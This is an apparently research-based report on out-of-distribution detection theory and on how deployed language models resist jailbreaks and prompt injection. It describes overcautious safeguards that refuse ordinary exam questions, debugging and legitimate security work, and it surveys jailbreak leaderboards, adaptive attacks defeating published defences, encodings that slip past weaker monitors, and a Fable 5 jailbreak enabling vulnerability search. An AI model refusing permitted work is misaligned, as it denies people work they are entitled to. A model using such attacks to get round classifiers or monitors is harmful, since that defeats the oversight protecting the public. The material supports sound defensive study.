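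The 5% error may also not be truly "irreducible". The oracle is linear and uses only features from near the end of the network, so a more flexible detector, or one that uses earlier layers, could do better. Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Mysteries of the Deep* that earlier layers can help. They used CLIP to compare each picture with the names of the normal classes, and flagged pictures that matched none of them well. Combining several layers lowered the average FPR@95 from 45.6% to 29.0% for one version of CLIP. Some other models gained very little, and for a larger CLIP model, combining too many layers made detection worse.

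Newer detectors have also done much better than the 60% average. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) applied 21 detectors to a strong vision model, EVA-02. The best detector for each set had an FPR@95 of 16.9% on NINCO and 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the study picked the best detector after seeing the results, and the best detector varied by set. That variation fits the claim that the useful features depend on the unfamiliar inputs. On the paper's own benchmark, drawn from ImageNet's validation pictures, the best FPR@95 was about 64%, 3.8 times as high as on NINCO.

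Mistakes in the benchmarks make both sides' numbers less certain. Some "unfamiliar" sets include familiar things. *ICONIC-444* (2026) cites hayfields, which overlap with the ImageNet class "hay", and aeroplanes in pictures of the sky. A detector that rightly accepts such pictures loses points. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark whose unfamiliar set included a class the model was trained on. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

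Scores can also be too high. *ICONIC-444* warns that pretrained models may already have seen similar pictures, as CLIP had seen drawings. Li and colleagues found that AUROC on ImageNet-OOD jumped suddenly for models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the source of the ImageNet-OOD pictures.

This affects how to interpret the positive results from Fort and colleagues and from Barkley and colleagues. A detector built on a broadly pretrained model can often flag pictures that differ from a chosen reference set, such as CIFAR-10, which is useful for an operator who wants to keep a system to a narrow task. But it may do worse on inputs that are new to the model as well as to the operator. The DNA experiment came closer to this case, and its AUROC was much lower. On this reading, the objection still applies to truly new inputs, but larger and more varied training data makes such inputs rarer.

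### What about language models?

Unfamiliar inputs are harder to define for a language model. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes that these models train on such a broad range of web text that the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar has become blurry. The usual scores also assume a fixed list of classes, which a model that writes free text doesn't have.

The problem is clearer when a model has a narrow job. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a cooking recipe sent to a language model trained to summarise news. An operator can collect normal requests and flag anything that differs from them, whatever the model saw in pretraining.

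Barkley and colleagues tested this on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. One task was to flag requests outside the set that an automated assistant handles. The simple Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose from 0.856 to 0.867 and then 0.903 as the models grew, compared with 0.791 for BERT, a language model from 2018. But newer and larger models were not always better. On the second task, telling film reviews from other text, the largest Qwen3 model scored 0.951, slightly below BERT's 0.965.

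Such a check can run before the model writes anything. ReSCOPED added about 5.4 milliseconds for the 4-billion-parameter model on one consumer graphics card, so compute is not a major obstacle to using it. Operators would still have to deal with the missed inputs and false alarms.

Confidence scores can fail on text as well as pictures. Li and colleagues tested BART, an older language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The FPR@95 was at least 95% on sentence pairs based on image captions and 83% to 88% on pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia. The caption result may not be a safety failure, because the task is the same and the model might still answer correctly, in which case flagging every caption would only create unnecessary work.

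For safety, the more important task is often to notice harmful behaviour in a situation that nobody anticipated. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested guard models, which are language models trained to spot misbehaviour by other models. They generalised poorly to settings that were not in their training. Larger guard models did better, but adding an OOD detector also helped and can make up for a large difference in size. The best combination built on a model with 1.5 billion parameters matched or beat a guard model 20 times as large without a detector. Training on more varied examples also helped with some new settings, but not reliably.

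Language models also make things up when answering familiar questions, so detecting unfamiliar inputs cannot catch every error. Some researchers apply similar methods to the answer instead of the input. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, treat each choice of the next token as a classification, which lets them adapt OOD scores to it. They report strong results in detecting false statements in reasoning tasks, without extra training.

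However, a model's internal features may add little to the information already in its output. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a strong detector from information in the output, then added the model's internal features. The detector's AUROC rose by only about 0.004 for free-form answers and 0.039 for multiple-choice questions.

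## Can detection be guaranteed in principle?

Benchmarks test a detector on the unfamiliar inputs that someone thought to collect. A guarantee would have to cover the rest too, and theorists have worked out some of the conditions under which one is possible. Their results concern out-of-distribution, or foreign, inputs, which may or may not look strange.

### Every score has blind spots

For any detector, there is some possible source of foreign inputs against which it does no better than guessing. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved this in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, even for a detector with exact information about how likely each normal input is.

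Suppose that each normal input consists of two independent measurements, both following a standard bell curve. On a graph, these inputs form a round cloud, and a point's likelihood depends only on its distance from the centre. A foreign source produces points with the same distribution of distances, but all on one diagonal line. Anyone who saw a hundred of them on a graph would notice the line. But a detector that scores each point by its likelihood can't tell the two sources apart. If its threshold flags 5% of normal points, it also flags 5% of foreign ones. The typicality test from the previous section fails too, because it uses only the likelihood.

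Another score could catch this source, for example by flagging points close to the diagonal, but it would miss other sources. A score reduces an input with many dimensions to one number, so very different inputs can have the same score. A foreign source can therefore match the usual distribution of scores even though its inputs are distributed differently.

The proof covers only detectors that judge one input at a time, and a system may never receive inputs from the sources its detector misses. However, an attacker who knows how the detector scores inputs can search for those sources. A claim that a detector catches foreign inputs is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which ones.

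### Overlaps and gaps

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked a more modest question, whether an algorithm that trains only on normal examples can approach the lowest achievable error as the number of examples grows. They found that no algorithm can do this for every possible pair of normal and foreign sources.

One reason is overlap, where the same input could come from either source. Suppose that normal inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and foreign inputs evenly between 0.8 and 1.8. An input of 0.9 could be either. A detector that accepts everything between 0.8 and 1 misses 20% of foreign inputs, while one that flags everything there raises false alarms on 20% of normal inputs. If α is the share of inputs that are foreign, the lowest achievable error is

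0.2 · min(α, 1 − α),

or 10% when half the inputs are foreign.

The algorithm only has to match the best detector, so some error is allowed. But which detector is best depends on α. The best one accepts the shared range when foreign inputs are rare and flags it when they are common. The training examples are the same in both cases, so collecting more of them doesn't help the algorithm choose. Fang and colleagues suspect that some near-OOD tasks involve this kind of overlap.

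Detection can fail even without overlap. Suppose the training data consists of 100 points between 0 and 1, and foreign inputs can lie arbitrarily close to normal ones. The space between two neighbouring points could contain normal inputs that haven't come up yet, or foreign ones. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that no algorithm can solve this problem in general. They also found further assumptions that make it solvable.

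| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Can enough normal examples give a good detector? | Is there a fixed number that is always enough? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap of known size separates normal from foreign inputs | Yes | Yes, if normal inputs lie within a limited range |
| Normal or foreign inputs have a smooth density | Yes | Yes, if normal inputs lie within a limited range |
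| Normal inputs fill a convex region, one without dents or holes | Not in two or more dimensions | No |
| The same, and normal inputs have a density, so they don't concentrate on points or lines | Yes | No |

The easiest assumption to use is that a gap separates normal inputs from foreign ones. If the gap is 0.1 wide, everything within 0.1 of a training example must be normal, so a detector can accept those inputs and flag the rest. It never misses a foreign input, and false alarms become rarer as training examples cover more of the normal range.

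The number of examples needed can be enormous, though. On a line from 0 to 1, each example covers a stretch at most 0.2 long, so five well-placed examples could be enough. In a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, each example covers at most 0.2^d of the volume, so covering the cube takes at least 5^d examples. That is about 10 million for 10 dimensions and 95 trillion for 20.

Garov and Chaudhuri point out that gaps can be easier to find in a trained network's features than in raw inputs. This may partly explain why larger DINOv3 models were better at near-OOD detection. Fang and colleagues also proved that far-OOD detection, which they define by such a gap, is learnable with a suitable model, and that larger networks are more likely to be suitable. Fang and Li (2024) extended the theory to the usual evaluation measures in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, and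 found that detection was still impossible in some settings and learnable in others.

### Detecting an attack and resisting it

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting a picture altered by an attacker is closely linked to classifying it correctly. Many researchers have assumed that detection is much easier.

In this proof, a detector is a classifier that may also refuse to answer. It is robust on a picture x if it labels x correctly and, for every change of size up to ε, either gives the correct label or refuses. From any such detector, one can build a classifier that always answers and is robust to changes up to ε/2. Suppose an attacker changes x by at most ε/2, producing x̂. The new classifier then works as follows:

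1. It runs the detector on x̂ and uses the label if there is one.
2. If the detector refuses, it searches all pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and uses that picture's label.

The search always succeeds, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. Any picture the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector can't have given it a wrong label. The same reasoning explains why a code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

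The theorem doesn't provide a practical classifier, because the search is far too large to carry out exactly. With ε at 8/255, the search covers changes of up to 4/255 to each colour value, so each can take up to nine values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, which makes up to 9^3,072 pictures, or about 10^2,931.

But the construction needs no extra training data, so if robust classification requires a certain amount of data, detecting changes up to twice as large requires at least as much. Schmidt and colleagues' result that robustness can require many more training examples therefore applies to detection too. Computational limits don't carry over, so detection could still take less computation than robust classification.

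Conversely, a classifier that is robust to changes of ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust to changes of ε. The detector refuses an input whenever the classifier gives a different label to some picture within ε/2 of it. One leading CIFAR-10 classifier of the time had a robust accuracy of about 79% at 4/255 and 59% at 10/255, so an ideal detector built from it would reach about 79% at 8/255 and 59% at 20/255. The gain is substantial, but the detector may also refuse or mislabel about 21% of unaltered pictures in the first case and 41% in the second.

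Certified defences fit this pattern closely. One classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% at a perturbation size of 4/255, and a separately developed detector had 37% at 8/255.

Many published detectors seemed to do far better than this. Tramèr examined 14 and found that the results for 12 of them implied classifiers much more robust than any known. For example, one CIFAR-10 detector's reported results implied a classifier with 75% robust accuracy, compared with 30% for the best known classifier against the same changes. Either the detector was an unrecognized breakthrough in robust classification, or its developers tested it against attacks that were too weak.

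Weak tests are the more likely explanation, given the history of such detectors. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors and defeated them all with attacks designed for each one. Five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple pictures. One detector caught 98.5% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker ignored it, but attacks that took it into account always succeeded, with changes to the images only about 10% larger on average.

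Tramèr's theorem applies only when distances between inputs add up in the usual way. It doesn't cover stickers placed on a picture if their size is measured by the number of neighbouring pixels they cover. It also doesn't settle how hard jailbreaks are to detect, because an attacker can write anything and there may be no single correct answer.

### Learning when to refuse

The impossibility results for foreign inputs assume that a detector learns from normal examples alone and judges each input separately. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops both assumptions. Its algorithm examines a whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before deciding which ones to refuse to answer. Its guarantee holds even if an attacker chooses the batch with full knowledge of the classifier and the algorithm.

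The guarantee assumes that the correct answers follow the same rule in training and in use, and that this rule belongs to a known family of limited complexity. The VC dimension d measures this complexity as the size of the largest set of inputs that rules in the family can label in every possible way.

For example, suppose the rule is to answer "yes" inside some interval of numbers and "no" outside it. The training examples are labeled "yes" from 3 to 6, and "no" at 2 or below and at 7 or above. The interval must start between 2 and 3 and end between 6 and 7. An algorithm that refuses inputs in those two ranges can answer all others correctly.

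The problem is harder if every training example is "no", because the "yes" interval could then lie between any two neighbouring examples. The algorithm refuses only where many test inputs fall between the same two examples, and answers "no" elsewhere, because refusing every input that falls between examples would mean refusing almost everything. An attacker who finds one mistake and repeats it thousands of times creates such a cluster, which a detector that judges inputs one at a time would miss.

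The general algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a classifier. It then searches the family for another rule that gives the same answers on the training examples but different answers on many test inputs. It refuses the inputs where the two disagree, and repeats the search until no rule disagrees on more than a small share of the test inputs. The correct rule is in the family and fits the training data, so if the classifier were still wrong on more than that share, the search would have found that rule and continued.

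With n training examples and n test inputs, the share of test inputs answered wrongly and the share of normal inputs refused are each at most about

√((2d/n) · log₂(2n)).

For d = 10 and n = 1 million, this is about 2%. Lowering both limits to one in a million would take about 10^15 training examples. If the operator accepts refusals on 1% of normal inputs, limiting wrong answers to one in a million takes about 74 billion examples. Large neural networks can have a VC dimension in the millions or higher. With a million examples, the formula then gives a limit above 100%, which guarantees nothing.

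The cost in refusals depends on how much the inputs have changed:

share of test inputs refused ≤ share of normal inputs refused + distance between the two sources.

The distance between two sources is the smallest share of inputs one would have to replace to turn one source into the other. If attackers replace 30% of the traffic, the guarantee allows the algorithm to refuse that 30% in addition to its usual refusals. If the two sources don't overlap, the algorithm can refuse every input and still meet the guarantee.

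Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simple version of their method on handwritten letters. Half the test inputs were normal, and the other half were thousands of nearly identical copies of letters that the classifier got wrong. Most of the inputs their method refused to classify were copies, while an existing method that judged each letter separately got every copy wrong.

Waiting for a batch is reasonable for a daily review of uploaded images, but a self-driving car needs an answer immediately. The algorithm also doesn't make a classifier robust to small changes in its inputs. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) notes that its own algorithms have the same limitation, although they may refuse to classify the changed inputs.

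### How many alarms are real?

False alarms become a bigger problem when foreign inputs are rarer than the 1% assumed earlier. Suppose one input in 10,000 is foreign, and a detector catches 95% of foreign inputs but raises false alarms on 1% of normal ones. A million inputs would give the following results.

| | Foreign | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |
| Accepted | 5 | 989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

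Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are real. Catching all 100 foreign inputs would raise this only to 0.99%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 normal inputs to about one in 10,500.

More compute can help here. Suppose a second detector with the same error rates checks every alarm and makes mistakes independently of the first. It would keep about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones, so almost half of the remaining alarms would be real. It would run on only about 1% of inputs, so even if it used 50 times as much compute per input as the first, total detection compute would rise by only about half. But two detectors that rely on similar features will often raise the same false alarms, and the second can't catch foreign inputs that the first accepted.

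### Which limits can compute move?

Compute can reduce errors that come from an inaccurate model of normal data. Zhang and colleagues think such errors explain why Glow assigned higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 pictures. They argue that the source of CIFAR-10 pictures would never produce a picture of a house number, so an accurate model would give such pictures a probability of zero.

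A tiny error can cause this failure. Suppose there are a million equally likely normal pictures and 100 foreign ones, and that a model wrongly gives the foreign pictures a combined probability of one in 10,000. Each foreign picture then has a probability of one in a million, slightly higher than that of each normal picture. The model would still generate normal pictures 99.99% of the time, and its average score on normal data would be almost perfect. Ordinary training therefore does little to correct the mistake, however much compute is available.

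When the sources overlap, a more accurate model can be a worse detector. Zhang and colleagues used pictures generated by one Glow model as their normal data, so they knew the exact likelihoods. They briefly trained a second Glow model on those pictures. The exact likelihoods detected photographs of celebrities with an AUROC of 0.96, while the second model's rough estimates reached 0.98.

No amount of compute can remove the error caused by overlap. If an input could have come from either source, determining which one requires more information, such as a second photograph or a record of the input's origin. Compute alone also can't recover information that a detector's features leave out, as in the cats-and-dogs example from Li and colleagues, although more varied training data can help.

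Computation may be an obstacle for algorithms that can refuse inputs, even when they have enough data. Rejectron repeatedly has to find the rule that best fits a set of examples, which can be intractable even for simple families of rules. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that, when the data can be arbitrary, accepting or refusing a whole batch of inputs is as hard as deciding on each input separately. Even for rules with a flat boundary, an efficient algorithm for either task would also solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory.

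They also found that this obstacle can be avoided for flat boundaries if, before receiving the test data, the algorithm can get correct labels for inputs it chooses. It can then learn efficiently when to refuse, whatever the training and test data look like. In this case, paying someone to label well-chosen examples can achieve what extra compute alone might not.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under a cryptographic assumption, for some language models no input filter that runs much faster than the model can catch every harmful prompt.

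## How well do deployed systems withstand attack, and why have some improved?

A filter that can't catch every harmful prompt is still useful if another defence catches some of what it misses. Companies that run large language models therefore combine several defences. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, use separate classifiers to check its inputs and outputs, and monitor how customers use it.

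### Layers of defence

Refusal training changes the main model. Classifiers are additional models that can block a request before it reaches the main model, or an answer before it reaches the user. Some check the main model's written reasoning or internal activity instead of the request or answer. Monitoring is slower and looks for signs of misuse across many conversations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes all three layers of defense for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk also get a version that refuses more.

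The best-known classifiers are Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which learn from examples generated from a written set of rules about what is allowed. Anthropic first deployed them with its Opus 4 model in May 2025.

Suppose that refusal training misses 1% of attacks and that a classifier also misses 1%. The share of attacks that get past both is

P(model misses) × P(classifier misses, given that the model has missed).

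If the model and the classifier each miss 1% of attacks and fail independently, 0.01% of attacks get past both. But the classifier may miss far more than 1% of the attacks that fool the model.

| Classifier's miss rate on attacks that fooled the model | Attacks that get past both layers |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent failures) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 |

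In every row, each layer still misses only 1% of all attacks. Testing the layers separately therefore can't show how well they work together.

Layers of defense often fail for the same reason. For example, an attacker might write a request in an unusual encoding that the model can decode but that rarely appeared in its refusal training. A weaker classifier monitoring the model may not be able to decode it at all. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that greater ability can make a model easier to attack in this way unless its monitors improve too.

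One layer of safeguards sometimes stops requests that another lets through. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening when its biological classifiers were switched off. Every version with the full set of safeguards refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated model that refused all the requests even without the classifiers.

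### Four flagship models, one set of attacks

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of leading models' safeguards. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced attacker put together another 500.

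Timm and colleagues tested the attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats). To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. Attacks that worked on at least half were tried on 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half were tried on the full 72. The team called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one domain.

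| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

For cyber requests alone, the cost for Grok 4.5 was $24, according to FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). All the figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

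The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound, because 1,000 random attempts produced no jailbreak whose cost could be measured. If three in every thousand random attacks worked, a test of this size would still find none about 5% of the time.

The automated judge may also have missed some successful attacks. When Timm and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels on 600 responses, it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If those misses are spread evenly, a jailbreak that works on 90% of requests would score about 69% and wouldn't count as universal. The error rates were similar enough across models that the errors probably don't affect the ranking. The judge also didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

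The most important limitation is that all the attacks were static, meaning the researchers fixed each one in advance and didn't revise it in response to the target's answers. They left out attacks that learn from the target because running them on so many requests would have been too expensive, although they note that such attacks can work where static ones stop making progress. The results therefore show that GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 resist widely available tricks, which is a lower standard than resisting a determined attacker.

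### Compute or investment in defence?

The large gap in robustness between four companies' flagship models suggests that general ability isn't enough to make a model robust. So does the comparison between Grok 4.5 and its predecessor, Grok 4.3. The expert attacks found ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but they found about as many as before, or more, in each of the other four domains. An overall gain in ability would probably have had a more even effect, so targeted work on biology seems a likelier explanation.

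Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of building and testing layered defences. They didn't compare how much compute the companies used to train their models, so their test can't separate the effect of compute from other differences. But UK AISI reached a similar conclusion from different evidence. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with their robustness in the 2025 competition with 1.8 million attempts. The scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

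In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of UK AISI's team that attacks models, notes that more capable models tended to be slightly more robust. But this effect was small compared with the improvement from targeted defences. UK AISI tested how well two leading systems, released six months apart, resisted requests about biological misuse. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first, using a publicly known attack. The second required a new attack and over seven hours, roughly 40 times as much effort.

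That is a large improvement, but two systems are not enough to establish a trend. Davies also calls the time needed a "pretty rough metric". That time depends on who is attacking and what they already know. UK AISI also found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by then.

The same report shows that the gains can be narrow. Davies describes a model that took around five hours to break on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Both figures are for the same model, so training compute can't explain the difference. The company had put extra work into defending against biological misuse.

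In tests by *aiXamine* (2026), larger models did not always resist jailbreaks better than smaller ones from the same family. A Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters scored 99.5 out of 100 for jailbreak resistance, and one with 122 billion scored 99.2. OpenAI's open models did improve with size, from 87.7 at 20 billion parameters to 91.9 at 120 billion. Differences between companies were much larger on PAIR, an attack in which a language model revises its prompts after seeing the target's answers. Claude 4.5 scored 96, GPT-5 scored 75 and Gemini 3 scored 20. All three scored at least 94 on the two other kinds of attack in the test.

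Compute still matters for defence. Classifiers and reasoning monitors have to run on a great deal of traffic, and OpenAI reports a "significant compute cost" for one of the monitoring systems it uses with GPT-6 Astra. Training GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacking model, also took a great deal of compute. The evidence suggests that using compute to improve a model's general ability does not produce robustness as a by-product. But it is compatible with the view that compute used for defence works well, as are the controlled experiments on models of different sizes.

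Even a very well-defended model doesn't protect the public if attackers can switch to one with weaker defenses. They can download open models such as Qwen3.5 and run them without any outside classifiers. UK AISI found that simple techniques can remove such models' trained refusals at little cost, so we can infer little from a score of 99 about how someone could misuse a downloaded copy. UK AISI argues in its report that strong safeguards on the most capable systems are still worth having, because they delay dangerous uses and give society time to prepare.

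### Progress against prompt injection

OpenAI's models have quickly become more resistant to prompt injection. According to The Hacker News (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often on the company's test of direct attacks as GPT-5.5, which was released four months earlier. In a direct attack, the user tries to override instructions that should take priority, whereas the hidden attacks discussed earlier are indirect.

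OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of indirect attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell by a factor of 18. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks. OpenAI trained it with an updated version of the adversarial training used for GPT-5.6. It then tested the result with the automated evaluations it had built around GPT-Red, so some of the test attacks probably resembled those used in training.

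An outside test found a smaller improvement. The security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 attacks from its 2026 competitions, covering coding, computer use and other tools. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts in a given scenario would succeed 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% of the time against Astra, which was tested with its safeguards on. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, these figures would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, a three- to fourfold improvement. The attacks predate Astra's release, so an attacker who studied Astra might do better.

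OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't include the effect of the classifiers that protect the model in normal use. They also somewhat exaggerate the difference between the models, because OpenAI's attacking models designed the fixed test prompts to break earlier models. To check whether the gains were general, OpenAI took half of those prompts from an attacker that hadn't supplied any training data. It also tried new attackers that adjusted their approach over several turns, and Astra again did better than earlier models.

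Anthropic's results show a weaker link between robustness and general ability. In 2026, it released Mythos 5, a more capable model than Opus 4.8, along with Fable 5, the same model with extra safeguards. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. But it scored between Opus 4.8 and an earlier Mythos model on tests of attacks during coding and computer use.

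### When attackers adapt

The strongest evidence against trusting published defences comes from a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates close to zero. The attacks were designed or tuned for each defence, with no tight limit on the attacker's compute.

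| Type of defence | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks that the attacker doesn't know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
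| | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

The rates aren't directly comparable, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test where they could. But adaptive attacks clearly succeeded more often than static ones. MetaSecAlign, for instance, let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks and 96% of adaptive ones.

People did even better than the automated attacks. In an online competition, more than 500 participants collectively succeeded every time on a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. With small changes to images, by contrast, simple algorithms find attacks far more reliably than people do. A language-model defence that survives every automated attack may therefore still fail against a creative person.

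Nasr and colleagues also found that combining several detectors didn't solve the problem. Many successful injections looked like ordinary office notes, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block many harmless messages. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

These results don't show that every commercial system is as weak. Nasr and colleagues mostly tested one defence at a time, and three of the four detectors were small classifiers built on BERT, a 2018 language model. Their automated attack on the detectors also had access to each one's confidence score for whether an input was malicious, which a company can hide. Companies can also ban accounts that make many suspicious attempts. But in February 2026, UK AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.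 It is one of the adaptive methods that the FAR.AI test left out.

*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), covers 7,826 harmful requests and also shows a gap between static and adaptive attacks, though a smaller one. Disguising a request in a fixed way almost never worked. Most successes came from attacks that kept revising their prompts, and the strongest of these broke Opus 4.8 on roughly one request in nine. Opus 4.8 had no universal jailbreaks in the FAR.AI test, so a model can do perfectly on that test and still fail fairly often against an attacker who adapts.

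### The Fable 5 jailbreak

A weakness in Fable 5 had already come to light soon after its release. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, and that on June 12 the US government issued a directive banning Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for people who weren't US citizens. Anthropic couldn't tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended access for everyone.

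The government reportedly acted because Amazon had found a jailbreak that let Fable 5 search for security flaws in software, something its safeguards were supposed to prevent. Anthropic described the jailbreak as "narrow" and said it gave attackers no more help than other public models did. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and the model returned the next day with a new system to detect and block jailbreak attempts.

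FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of July 13, so its result applies to the repaired model. A company is better off if it can respond to a newly found attack within weeks. But this repair came only after someone found and reported the attack, and an attacker who found it would have kept it secret.

The dispute also showed that "jailbroken" is too crude a description. Anthropic later proposed a draft scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that adds nothing scores 0 overall, whatever its other ratings. The June jailbreak would score 0 if Anthropic's account of it is right. That makes the scale convenient for Anthropic, though it also reflects a real difference between a model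 that repeats public knowledge and one that gives attackers a new capability.

### The cost in refused requests

Any classifier can catch more attacks by blocking more requests, including harmless ones. Suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score, and the scores of harmless and harmful requests form two bell curves of the same width. The distance between the curves' centres, divided by that width, measures how well the classifier tells harmful requests from harmless ones.

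| Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked, distance 4 | Harmless requests blocked, distance 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.9% | 0.04% |
| 99% | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| 99.9% | 18% | 2.8% |

Moving down a column requires no extra compute, but users get more refusals. Because attacks are rare, even a small share of harmless requests can greatly outnumber them. Moving to the right requires a better classifier, which more compute or better training data could help produce.

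Anthropic deliberately accepts some of these refusals. It blocks requests within a "safety margin" around the harmful ones, and made that margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It intends to block activities such as writing software exploits, which security professionals do legitimately but which could cause great harm. In practice, the margin also covers many lower-risk tasks, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and occasionally includes ordinary debugging.

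*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how this affected independent testing before the June suspension. When a classifier flagged a request, either Opus 4.8 answered it instead or the user got a refusal. The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 both ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 ranked second among all models, with 93.18%, when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions, but 94th, with 55.56%, when refusals counted as failures.

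The fall of almost 38 points comes entirely from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. The classifiers must have blocked at least that share of the questions, although these are exam questions, not requests for weapons. Vals AI also found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity.

The safeguards interfered much less with work outside the sensitive subjects. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. In another collection of tests, by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, about 8% of tasks went to Opus 4.8. About 35% did on Agents' Last Exam, which sets long tasks with checkable results.

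FAR.AI's leaderboard doesn't measure how often models refuse legitimate requests, because it scores them only on harmful ones. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Some of Fable 5's strength in that test may therefore come from its wide margin rather than from an ability to distinguish attacks from legitimate work. OpenAI also expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt more legitimate work at launch than it ultimately intends, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. For the model without those safeguards, it reports safer responses to harmful requests and fewer refusals of harmless ones.

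Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index on December 1 that combines five sets of tests, including one that uses common jailbreak techniques. Each model is tested on harmful requests and harmless ones on the same subjects. Its score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests it refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals.

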